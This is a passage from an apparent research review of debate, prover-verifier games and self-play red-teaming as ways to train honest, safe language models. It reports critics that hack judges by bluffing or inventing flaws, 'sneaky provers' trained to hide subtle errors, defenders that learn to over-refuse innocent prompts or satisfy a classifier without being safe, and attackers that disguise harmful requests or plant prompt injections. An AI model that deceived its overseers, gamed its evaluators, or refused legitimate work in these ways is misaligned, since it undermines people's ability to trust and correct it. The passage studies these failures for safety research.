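Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always has the last word. Speaking last does seem to help. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the pairings that spoke in turn. But the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same incentive and also spoke last, so these rules can't explain why the judge in that experiment did better.

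Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions before training, whereas their own model had to learn both. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can earn reward almost only by bluffing. The word limit is another likely cause. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, or more than 500 words, and the DeepMind critic also hacked its judge when it had no limit. An experiment that changed one of these conditions at a time could settle the question, but neither team has run one.

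### Does the critic need training?

If training the critic causes dishonest criticism, a developer could avoid it by training only the solver. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without any training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and recorded the judge's score for every combination. They could then simulate a better solver by picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions, and a better critic by picking the most damaging of ten critiques.

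The study used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs written in Lean. With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary critique generally improved accuracy and counteracted judge hacking, the selection of wrong solutions that the judge rates highly. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the puzzles and programming questions but lowered it on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate.

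One of the programming questions shows that a winning critique can rest on a false calculation. The question asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network, and the solver's formula was wrong. A weak critique tested the formula on a hub with two neighbors, but miscalculated and accepted the formula's answer of 6. A strong critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge gave the solver no chance of being right. The correct answer is 5, so the strong critique was right to reject the formula but had also miscalculated.

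Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and they infer that the two players have to learn together. The results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten is mild pressure compared with a full training run, and the solver may not yet have found what a fixed critic misses. Gould and colleagues had also forbidden their critic to concede, so it was adversarial from the start and had less to gain from further selection. They acknowledge that their method can't detect small effects, or tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on others.

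A follow-up comment on their post reports that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. If this holds up in training, developers could get much of the benefit of criticism without rewarding harshness.

### When a judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues went further and removed the conflict of interest by letting the critic agree with the solver. They didn't train either model. They found that the critic helps only if it recognises correct answers better than the unaided judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from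 the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat it.

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did less of its own work when it had a critic. In one pair, reviews of the judge's correct verdicts showed that it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Otherwise, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

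*When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems and finds a benefit in five of eight pairs. One judge that usually benefited had a recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge was often just approving the critic's opinion.

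Such a judge works well with a critic that is trying to be accurate. Here the critics mostly erred by failing to object and seldom made up a flaw. A critic trained on a zero-sum reward would learn to exploit the judge's trust, as Bob did with the weakened judge. Good verdicts with untrained models therefore don't show that a judge is safe to train against.

The difference may also explain why rebuttals didn't help in the study by Elasky and colleagues but did help the weakened judge in the study by Kenton and colleagues. A solver has little to rebut when the critic is sincere, but much more when the critic is inventing quotations.

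### What mathematics can show about other tasks

Every experiment with a trained solver and critic used competition mathematics, because researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. These comparisons showed that reward and accuracy can diverge, and that a critic can delay the divergence. Debate would be most valuable for work such as open-ended research, where no such comparison is possible.

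Debate probably looks more effective in mathematics than it would in some other fields. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues could solve two thirds of the problems unaided, and it detected bluffs by redoing the algebra. A judge of a research proposal or an essay often has no calculation to redo, so it may find it much harder to tell a persuasive objection from a sound one. Competition problems also have fairly short solutions, so these experiments barely tested arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

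In another respect, mathematics may put debate at a disadvantage. The judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, so a flaw in her reasoning did not always show that she was wrong, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to be sure. If the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, a critic could win by pointing to a single bad step, as the original proposal intended.

Judge hacking may carry over to new subjects more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their problems, improvements in persuading the judge transferred to new problems better than improvements in solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A model that learns tricks for impressing a judge on a few badly supervised tasks might then use them on all the others.

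For tasks without known answers, the researchers propose using a small model as the judge during training and measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is never used in training. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge. But if both judges favored a confident tone, the reward and the measured quality would both rise while the work got worse.

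## Do prover-verifier games reward honest proofs?

Unlike debate, a prover-verifier game has no rival to point out an argument's flaws, so the verifier has to detect them itself. A prover therefore has a reason to write honest proofs only if the verifier accepts those and rejects the rest. Whether training produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first and on whether the trainer already knows the right answers.

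### Who moves first

Anil and colleagues show why the order matters with a very small game, equivalent to this one. A program either works or is broken, with equal probability, and only the prover knows which. The prover can say nothing or show a certificate of whether the program works, and the certificate can't be false. The verifier then states the probability that the program works. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero if the verifier is sure that the program works and infinite if the verifier is sure that it doesn't.

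Suppose the prover commits first. If it always shows its certificates, the verifier is certain, and the prover gets an infinite penalty whenever the program is broken. If it never shows them, the verifier can only assign a probability of 50%, and the penalty is 0.69 every time. The prover therefore commits to never showing certificates, and the verifier learns nothing.

If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can choose to accept a program only when the prover provides a certificate that the program works. The prover's best strategy is then to provide that certificate whenever it has one, and the verifier is always right. If both choose at the same time, these strategies form an equilibrium, but so do a prover that sends nothing and a verifier that ignores whatever the prover sends.

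It also matters when the players learn which question they face. The table groups the eight possible orders.

| Order of choices | Result in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses after the question is known | The verifier always gives the known answer and needs no proof |
| The prover, then the verifier, then the question | The prover reveals nothing |
| Both players at once, then the question | Reliable proofs, or proofs that the verifier ignores |
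| The verifier first, then the prover and the question in either order | Reliable proofs only |

The last row assumes that the verifier can use a perfectly complete and sound method of checking, which accepts some proof of every true claim and no proof of any false one. (In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the prover commits first.)

### A prover that looks ahead

In training, neither player formally commits to a strategy. Each adjusts to what the other currently does, which works well in the certificate game. Suppose the prover starts by showing each certificate half the time. The verifier soon learns that a "works" certificate is always right, while silence leaves a 50% chance that the program works. As in the unravelling argument, the prover gains by showing that certificate more often, which makes silence stronger evidence that the program is broken. Once the prover shows the certificate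 for 90% of working programs and stays silent about all broken ones, silence means only a 9% chance that the program works. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent reaches the reliable protocol from any starting point where the prover sends every allowed message at least occasionally.

They also prove that a prover that takes the verifier's reaction into account moves in the opposite direction, towards silence, because the verifier will learn from anything the prover reveals. A capable model that understood how its verifier was being trained might have the same reason to be vague, although the experiments described here don't test this.

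In a visual version of the game, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to point to the plus, or to the most plus-like patch if there wasn't one, and the verifier learned to reject the fakes. The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. When they kept training the prover against it, the verifier still accepted no false claims. When they optimised the messages directly, 99% of the claims it accepted were true. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover resisted neither attack. These figures come from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best.

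### A prover with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and its instructions specify the role. As the sneaky prover, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. In the first round the solutions come from the starting model. Later rounds add solutions from all the earlier provers.
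2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning, assigning the roles at random.

Both models then return to their original weights, and only the growing set of solutions carries over. Freezing the verifier while the prover learns is a practical way to make the verifier move first.

Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, and let *V*′ be *V* minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. An answer fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. The reward that worked best is −1 if *V*′ is zero or negative. Otherwise, it is *V*′ if the answer fits the role and −*V*′ if it doesn't. The table gives some examples.

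| Solution | *V*′ | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect and convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or incorrect, but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

In this game, the trainers therefore intend the sneaky prover to deceive the verifier, which needs convincing false proofs to train on. By contrast, when the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates invented a flaw, it was exploiting the reward, sometimes against its instructions.

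The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. A developer could train the sneaky prover as a separate model and never deploy it, but the researchers did this only when testing finished verifiers.

### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium exists exactly when soundness and completeness hold, with completeness including the requirement that the helpful prover solve every problem correctly. If the verifier gave any credit to an incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution and the verifier would lose reward. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution.

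The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The reward must rank every solution that fits the prover's role above every solution that doesn't, and then rank those that fit by how convincing they are. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error. This is the hardest condition for a small verifier to meet, and the theorem is not evidence that a real one can.

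The reward in the table breaks the ranking condition because a helpful prover gets −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution and −0.8 for a convincing wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that satisfies the condition, which gave the prover the verifier's score if the answer fit its role and −2 if it didn't. Training went worse, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suggest that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout that training.

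"Correct" in these definitions refers only to the final answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates, so even perfect soundness would protect people from false answers but not from bad reasoning.

### What people could check

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions got easier to judge with each round, and by the last round they were as easy to check as the starting model's and far more often correct. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people. OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), emphasised that the gains in legibility transferred from weak models to people.

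The evidence about deception is weaker. People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

The game also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

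More recent models show a similar tension, though they weren't trained with the game. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 open models' reasoning to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a highly accurate model can still produce reasoning that helps weaker ones.

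### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, from February 2026, tests this idea. A solver is trained only for correctness and then frozen. A faithful translator rewrites its solution in a form that is easy to check, while a sneaky translator, which is given the right answer so that it can avoid it, writes a convincing case for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' work.

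The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax disappears, but the set-up almost guarantees this. The faithful translator is given the solver's final answer, told to end with it, and given a penalty of −2 if its own answer differs. On test problems, the two answers matched 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, as the paper acknowledges.

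The translator is instructed to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward compares only the final answers, so nothing in it directly keeps the translator's reasoning faithful. In one sample problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. The solver calculates 126 for the second day and adds 42. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version also calculates 126, but leaves out the addition and gives 168 as the answer. The sneaky version contains almost the same steps and gives 126. A reader who knew only these two write-ups could reasonably prefer the sneaky one.

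Being "faithful" also means supporting the solver's answer, which is wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the game that the paper's theorem covers, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a convincing write-up even when the solver's answer is false. The reward used in training instead penalises convincing write-ups of wrong answers, which is possible only because the trainer knows which answers are wrong. The researchers describe the later write-ups as shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people could check them more easily.

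### Questions without known answers

The helpful prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game gives true answers because the trainers compare its answers with an answer key. The verifier influences only how the prover argues for them. In the original game of Anil and colleagues, the prover's reward doesn't depend on the truth, but the verifier still learns from known answers. Neither game rewards honesty on questions that the trainers can't answer.

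Without an answer key, the prover's reward is just the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward with a single prover that had no assigned role. In each round they let it train until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on its solutions. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and the prover never fooled some medium-sized ones in all 8,000 training steps. But the researchers needed the answer key to retrain the verifier, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without one. In the flawed pilot study, people judged these provers' solutions no more accurately in later rounds.

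A developer could instead play the game on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of writing checkable proofs carries over to other questions. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this. In debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the models' skill at persuading the judge transferred to new problems better than their skill at mathematics, which is a reason for caution.

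### Liars stronger than the sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family of models as the helpful one. They argue that people only need to trust the verifier's judgment of the models they ask for answers. The definition does not cover a later model that is better at deception than any sneaky prover in training.

The researchers partly tested this by training new sneaky provers from scratch against already trained verifiers. A verifier pretrained with one thousandth of the prover's compute remained open to some attacks until the fifth round. With one hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. An attacker with more time or better methods might still succeed.

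The verifier's size relative to the prover also matters. Training worked with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. At one ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. At equal size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers may not have found the best settings for these two cases. But if the lower limit is real, the smallest verifiers that worked here would be too small for a prover ten times larger.

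Some guarantees don't depend on how clever the prover is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an already trained model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, a standard random test of a matrix multiplication exposes a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result passes five tests at most 1 time in 32. But a person who carries out each test correctly 98% of the time would, over five tests, wrongly reject a correct result in about one case in ten.

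This moves the difficulty to finding suitable checks, which may not exist for a policy memo or a research plan. Zhang and colleagues used a second model as the verifier and told the prover to defend wrong answers, most of which the verifier rejected. Those provers were following instructions and had not been trained against the verifier.

### More questions and more provers

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions and consult more than one prover. It also shows that the equivalence between equilibria and reliable proofs fails if the verifier may sometimes be wrong. In the paper's example, a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones at most 62.5% of the time. This is still useful, because ten independent repetitions would reduce the error to below 1%.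 But the example's initial prover is not in equilibrium, since it can raise one false claim's chance of acceptance from 37.5% to 62.5% by changing its message.

They also argue that an equilibrium can be unreliable. Their example mistakenly treats a message that every available verifier accepts as one that they all reject, but the concern is reasonable when the verifier's reward is an average. Suppose 99% of claims are true, and the only check that catches false claims also rejects 5% of true ones. A verifier that accepts everything is right 99% of the time, while one that uses the check is right only 95%.

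Hammond and Adam-Day score both the prover and the verifier on the verifier's worst errors over all questions. They prove that the two form a valid proof system exactly when they are in an approximate verifier-first equilibrium. A developer can't measure the worst case over all possible questions, so they would have to add an adversary that searches for hard questions or assume that the training examples are representative enough.

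A verifier can settle more problems if it can ask questions. With a single message from the prover, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With many rounds of questions, it can settle problems in PSPACE, the class that debate also reaches. With two provers that cannot communicate during questioning, it can settle problems in NEXP, including some whose solutions are too long for it to read.

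Suppose a prover claims that three colours are enough to colour an enormous map so that no two neighbouring regions match. If the verifier asks one prover about two neighbouring regions, the prover can name any two different colours. If it instead asks two provers about one region each, neither knows which region the other was asked about. The verifier sometimes asks both about the same region to check that they agree, so they have to answer from a single fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, some pair of questions will expose them. (Real protocols are more elaborate, because on a huge map the verifier might almost never ask that pair.) The provers share a goal and may agree on a plan beforehand, so they could be copies of one model. But the guarantee fails if they can pass messages during questioning.

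In another version, Hammond and Adam-Day reward the prover for revealing nothing beyond the answer, which could stop others from copying a model by questioning it.

The main protocols were tested on Python programs, half of which contained a small bug, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two in which the verifier questioned one or two cooperating provers improved accuracy most, by around 11%. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

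However, the ranking depended on the training method. The original method trained the verifier only on conversations where it had reached the right verdict, which strengthened an early tendency to reject programs. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well on the programs that verifiers had always misjudged. Part of the original advantage of questioning a prover may therefore have come from how the verifiers were trained.

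## What does self-play red-teaming reward?

In self-play red-teaming, the attacker earns reward by disguising a prompt's purpose, so its deception is by design, like the sneaky prover's. The question about honesty therefore concerns the defender. A classifier usually scores the defender's replies, so training may produce a defender whose replies are scored as safe when they aren't.

### A proof that the defender ends up safe

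Liu and colleagues prove their safety theorem for a simplified zero-sum game. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe reply. According to the theorem, a defender in Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt.

In equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. Suppose it replied unsafely to one. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would have to be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the players would not be in equilibrium.

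This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but language models usually vary their replies. Suppose there are only two prompts. The best reply to the first is a refusal, which scores 0, and the best reply to the second is a helpful answer, which scores 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent the second prompt, the defender would give a helpful answer half the time and an unsafe one, which scores −1, the other half, for an average of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving replies it never has to give, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though half the replies to the second prompt would be unsafe.

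Refusing both prompts is also an equilibrium in this example, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useless defender. Also, "safe" means only that the reward model gives a score of at least zero.

The theorem leaves out the extra rewards for format and intent that Liu and colleagues use in training. They suggest treating these as constraints on the players' strategies, so that the remaining game stays zero-sum. But one of the constraints forbids the defender from refusing innocent requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy that the proof relies on. The proof would still work if some defender that meets the constraints handled every prompt safely, but the training is meant to produce such a defender.

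At the theorem's equilibrium, no prompt would get a harmful reply, but the theorem also doesn't show that training reaches that equilibrium. During training, the defender's replies were harmless almost 100% of the time. But on WildJailbreak, a test that includes harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, a trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters still replied harmfully to 37.2% of the disguised requests. The rate was 74.2% before training and 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks.

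### Why a defender might refuse too much

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same reward as Liu and colleagues, with a weight of 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for refusing or answering as appropriate. These weights give the defender the following reward.

| Defender's reply | Harmful prompt | Innocent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
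| Harmful reply | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A defender that could always recognise harmful prompts would earn 1.5 every time. But the attacker knows what the original request was for and the defender has to guess, so this is a game of hidden information, like poker. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability *p*, and a full answer to a harmful prompt would do harm. Refusing earns 0.5 + *p* on average and answering fully earns 1.5 − 3*p*, so refusing is better than answering fully whenever *p* is above one quarter.

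Half the starting requests are harmful. If the attacker could make harmful and innocent requests indistinguishable, a defender that refused everything would earn 1 on average, while one that answered everything would earn 0. Refusing innocent requests (over-refusal) would then be an equilibrium outcome that longer training wouldn't remove. A vague but harmless reply to every prompt would also earn 1, because the classifier doesn't check whether a reply is useful.

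Self-play red-teaming can make a model refuse many innocent prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model this way without private reasoning, its harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 67.5% to 2.4%, but the share of innocent prompts worded to look harmful that it answered also fell, from 98.4% to 52.8%. With private reasoning and extra training on ordinary conversations, it answered 93.6% of those innocent prompts but replied harmfully to 21.4% of the harmful ones. A different defence they tested, latent adversarial training, left the model answering only 0.4% of the plain innocent prompts in another test.

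Better refusals can make some of this caution less of a problem for users. *CHASE* (2026) gives the defender no reward for complying with a harmful prompt and at least 0.55 for any refusal. A second model adds a bonus if the defender explains its refusal and directs the user to safe information.

### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues strengthen the theorem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give its best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Since a refusal scores at least zero, every reply the defender gives must too. In the example with two prompts, it would have to give the helpful answer to the second prompt every time. This rules out both the occasional unsafe reply and the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything.

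The stricter theorem still relies on the reward model's definition of safety, and it assumes the defender can predict how each reply would score. Training can only approximate the stricter equilibrium, because the defender learns from the prompts the current attacker generates.

Wen and colleagues also split the attacker and defender into two models, arguing that opposite goals interfere when one model learns both. They first teach the attacker a range of rewriting styles, then alternate between training the attacker and the defender. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the disguised requests in another test, WildGuardTest, down from 36.5%. The rate was 25.5% for the version trained by Liu and colleagues.

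Wen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the Qwen model's results on WildJailbreak.

| Training | Harmful replies to harmful prompts | Innocent prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Both models trained | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method produced harmful replies more often than either simpler version, but it refused far fewer innocent prompts than the model trained without an attacker. That model answered 99.6% of plainly worded innocent prompts, so it had probably learned to treat a suspicious style as a sign of harm.

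Wen and colleagues report that the two models gradually settled into an equilibrium. The trained attacker succeeded against the trained defender 9.0% of the time, slightly less than an untrained attacker's 10.5%. But an automated attack method not used in training still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0% against the original model. The two models may have reached an equilibrium within the range of prompts the trained attacker could write, but other attackers could write prompts it hadn't found.

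### Giving up the zero-sum form

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker confuses the defender into producing gibberish, the defender loses because it has neither answered the request nor redirected it safely. In a zero-sum game, that means the attacker wins. The attacker may then learn to cause gibberish instead of finding prompts that lead to harmful replies.

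AdvGame gives the two players different goals. On a harmful request, the defender earns reward for redirecting the user to safe information, and the attacker earns reward if the defender complies. On an innocent request, the defender earns reward for complying, and the attacker earns reward if the defender redirects the user instead. Gibberish meets neither player's goal, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look innocent or innocent ones look harmful.

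The proof by Liu and colleagues no longer applies, because hurting the defender doesn't always help the attacker. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player is also penalized for drifting from its starting model. At the penalty strength they use, if the judge prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one 73% of the time, the odds of the unsafe reply fall by a factor of about 22,000. The odds never reach zero, and they would rise by the same factor if the judge preferred the unsafe reply 73% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the defender's reply can depend on whether the original request was harmful, but the real defender receives only the attacker's version, so over-refusal remains possible.

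The next table compares the three methods on the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak. The Qwen model has 7 billion parameters and the Llama model has 8 billion. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. used different judges, so the top three rows can't be compared directly with the bottom three.

| Tester and training method | Qwen: harmful replies | Qwen: innocent prompts answered | Llama: harmful replies | Llama: innocent prompts answered |
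|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen: none | 70.1% | 99.2% | 65.9% | 99.2% |
| Wen: Liu's method | 44.2% | 98.0% | 21.4% | 93.6% |
| Wen: own method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 14.7% | 96.8% |
| Paulus: none | 69.6% | 100.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Paulus: Liu's method | 41.1% | 98.4% | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| Paulus: own method | 8.5% | 94.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% |

(For Llama, Wen and colleagues copied the published figures for Liu's method, while Paulus and colleagues trained their own version.)

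AdvGame had the fewest harmful replies, but its Llama defender refused about 30% of the innocent prompts written in a suspicious style. In a separate test, it answered 88.0% of plain innocent prompts, slightly more than the original model. Changing the attacker's goal therefore hasn't solved the problem of telling a suspicious style from a harmful purpose.

The safety gain may also have little to do with dropping the zero-sum form. AdvGame's judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, and both players generate their training examples from a moving average of their recent versions. Without averaging, the Qwen defender's rate of harmful replies rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Freezing the attacker raised it only to 16.6%. The variant closest to Liu and colleagues' method had a harmful-reply rate of 22.3%, but it uses different rewards from that method and separate models, so the comparison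 doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

### Self-play at OpenAI's scale

*GPT-Red*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, applies self-play mainly to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The defender earns reward for ignoring these instructions and completing the user's task. Always refusing is therefore a poor strategy, unlike in the game that Liu and colleagues' theorem covers. The two players' rewards are usually not exact opposites, and the attacker gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise.

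OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. In early runs with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that training against many defenders gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others.

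Smaller controlled runs suggest that the training is stable. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to a new one. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, which is evidence against cycling. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily.

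OpenAI then trained its production model, GPT-5.6, on the weaker half of a set of attacks from GPT-Red. The researchers kept the stronger half for testing, along with several sets of tasks and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these unfamiliar attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 for scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded.

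GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks, which is evidence of robustness that doesn't depend on GPT-Red. But the contestants wrote those attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The results also provide little evidence about harmful requests in ordinary chat, on which GPT-Red has had less training.

### Errors that no opponent can point out

Self-play red-teaming avoids one difficulty of debate because neither player has to inform a third party. The reward model only has to score what the defender did. Players can still exploit the reward model's errors, as debaters can exploit a judge's, and the opponent is less help in correcting those errors than in debate.

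A red-team attacker can't argue with the classifier as a critic can with a judge. If the defender gives a harmful reply that the classifier labels safe, the attacker loses reward and learns to try something else. If the classifier flags a harmless reply, the attacker is rewarded for provoking more like it, and the defender learns to avoid them. The game therefore tends to leave missed harms uncorrected and to make the defender too cautious where the classifier raises false alarms.

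Two classification errors together can reward the defender more for complying with a harmful request than for refusing it. In Liu and colleagues' game, the classifier labels the attacker's rewritten prompt. If it wrongly labels both a harmful prompt and the harmful reply as harmless, the weights in the first table give the defender 1.5 for complying and 0.5 for refusing. Wen and colleagues label the prompt by the request it came from, so in the same situation the defender earns 1.5 for refusing and 0.5 for complying.

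Liu and colleagues argue that their defender did more than learn to satisfy its classifier, WildGuard, because it also improved when other models judged it. Later tests by the other two teams mostly support this argument. The table shows harmful replies by the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after Liu and colleagues trained it, according to three judges.

| Test | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard (Wen and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Paulus and colleagues) |
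|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

When the judge changes, most of the improvement on the first two tests remains, but the improvement on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, disappears. The defender may have learned replies to those prompts that satisfy WildGuard but not the other judges, though differences in how the teams ran the tests could also explain the result. Some harm could escape all these classifiers because, in their safety tests, both Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues showed the classifier only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

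Paulus and colleagues saw a similar problem during training. When their judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, both players' rewards looked better, but the Qwen defender's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They suggest that scores for single replies are easier to exploit, although the two judges' rewards are not directly comparable.

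In some of OpenAI's tasks, a program checks the outcome instead of a classifier, such as whether the defender revealed a secret number. The attacker still searched for mistakes in the checks. In one task, the defender had instructions not to use certain symbols, and the attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, which the program would count as a violation.

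## Which changes to the rules make truthful play pay?

Honesty loses these games for different reasons, so no single rule change makes it the better strategy. Earlier sections described four partial fixes: stated probabilities, word limits, mixed juries and verifiers that move first. Other weaknesses need other changes. The support for these ranges from proofs to an argument that its author later mostly withdrew.

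### When both sides have plenty of true evidence

In a short debate, each side may have more true evidence than it has time to present, so the judge sees the same amount from both. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows that the judge can still find out which side has more evidence by announcing a suitable rule beforehand.

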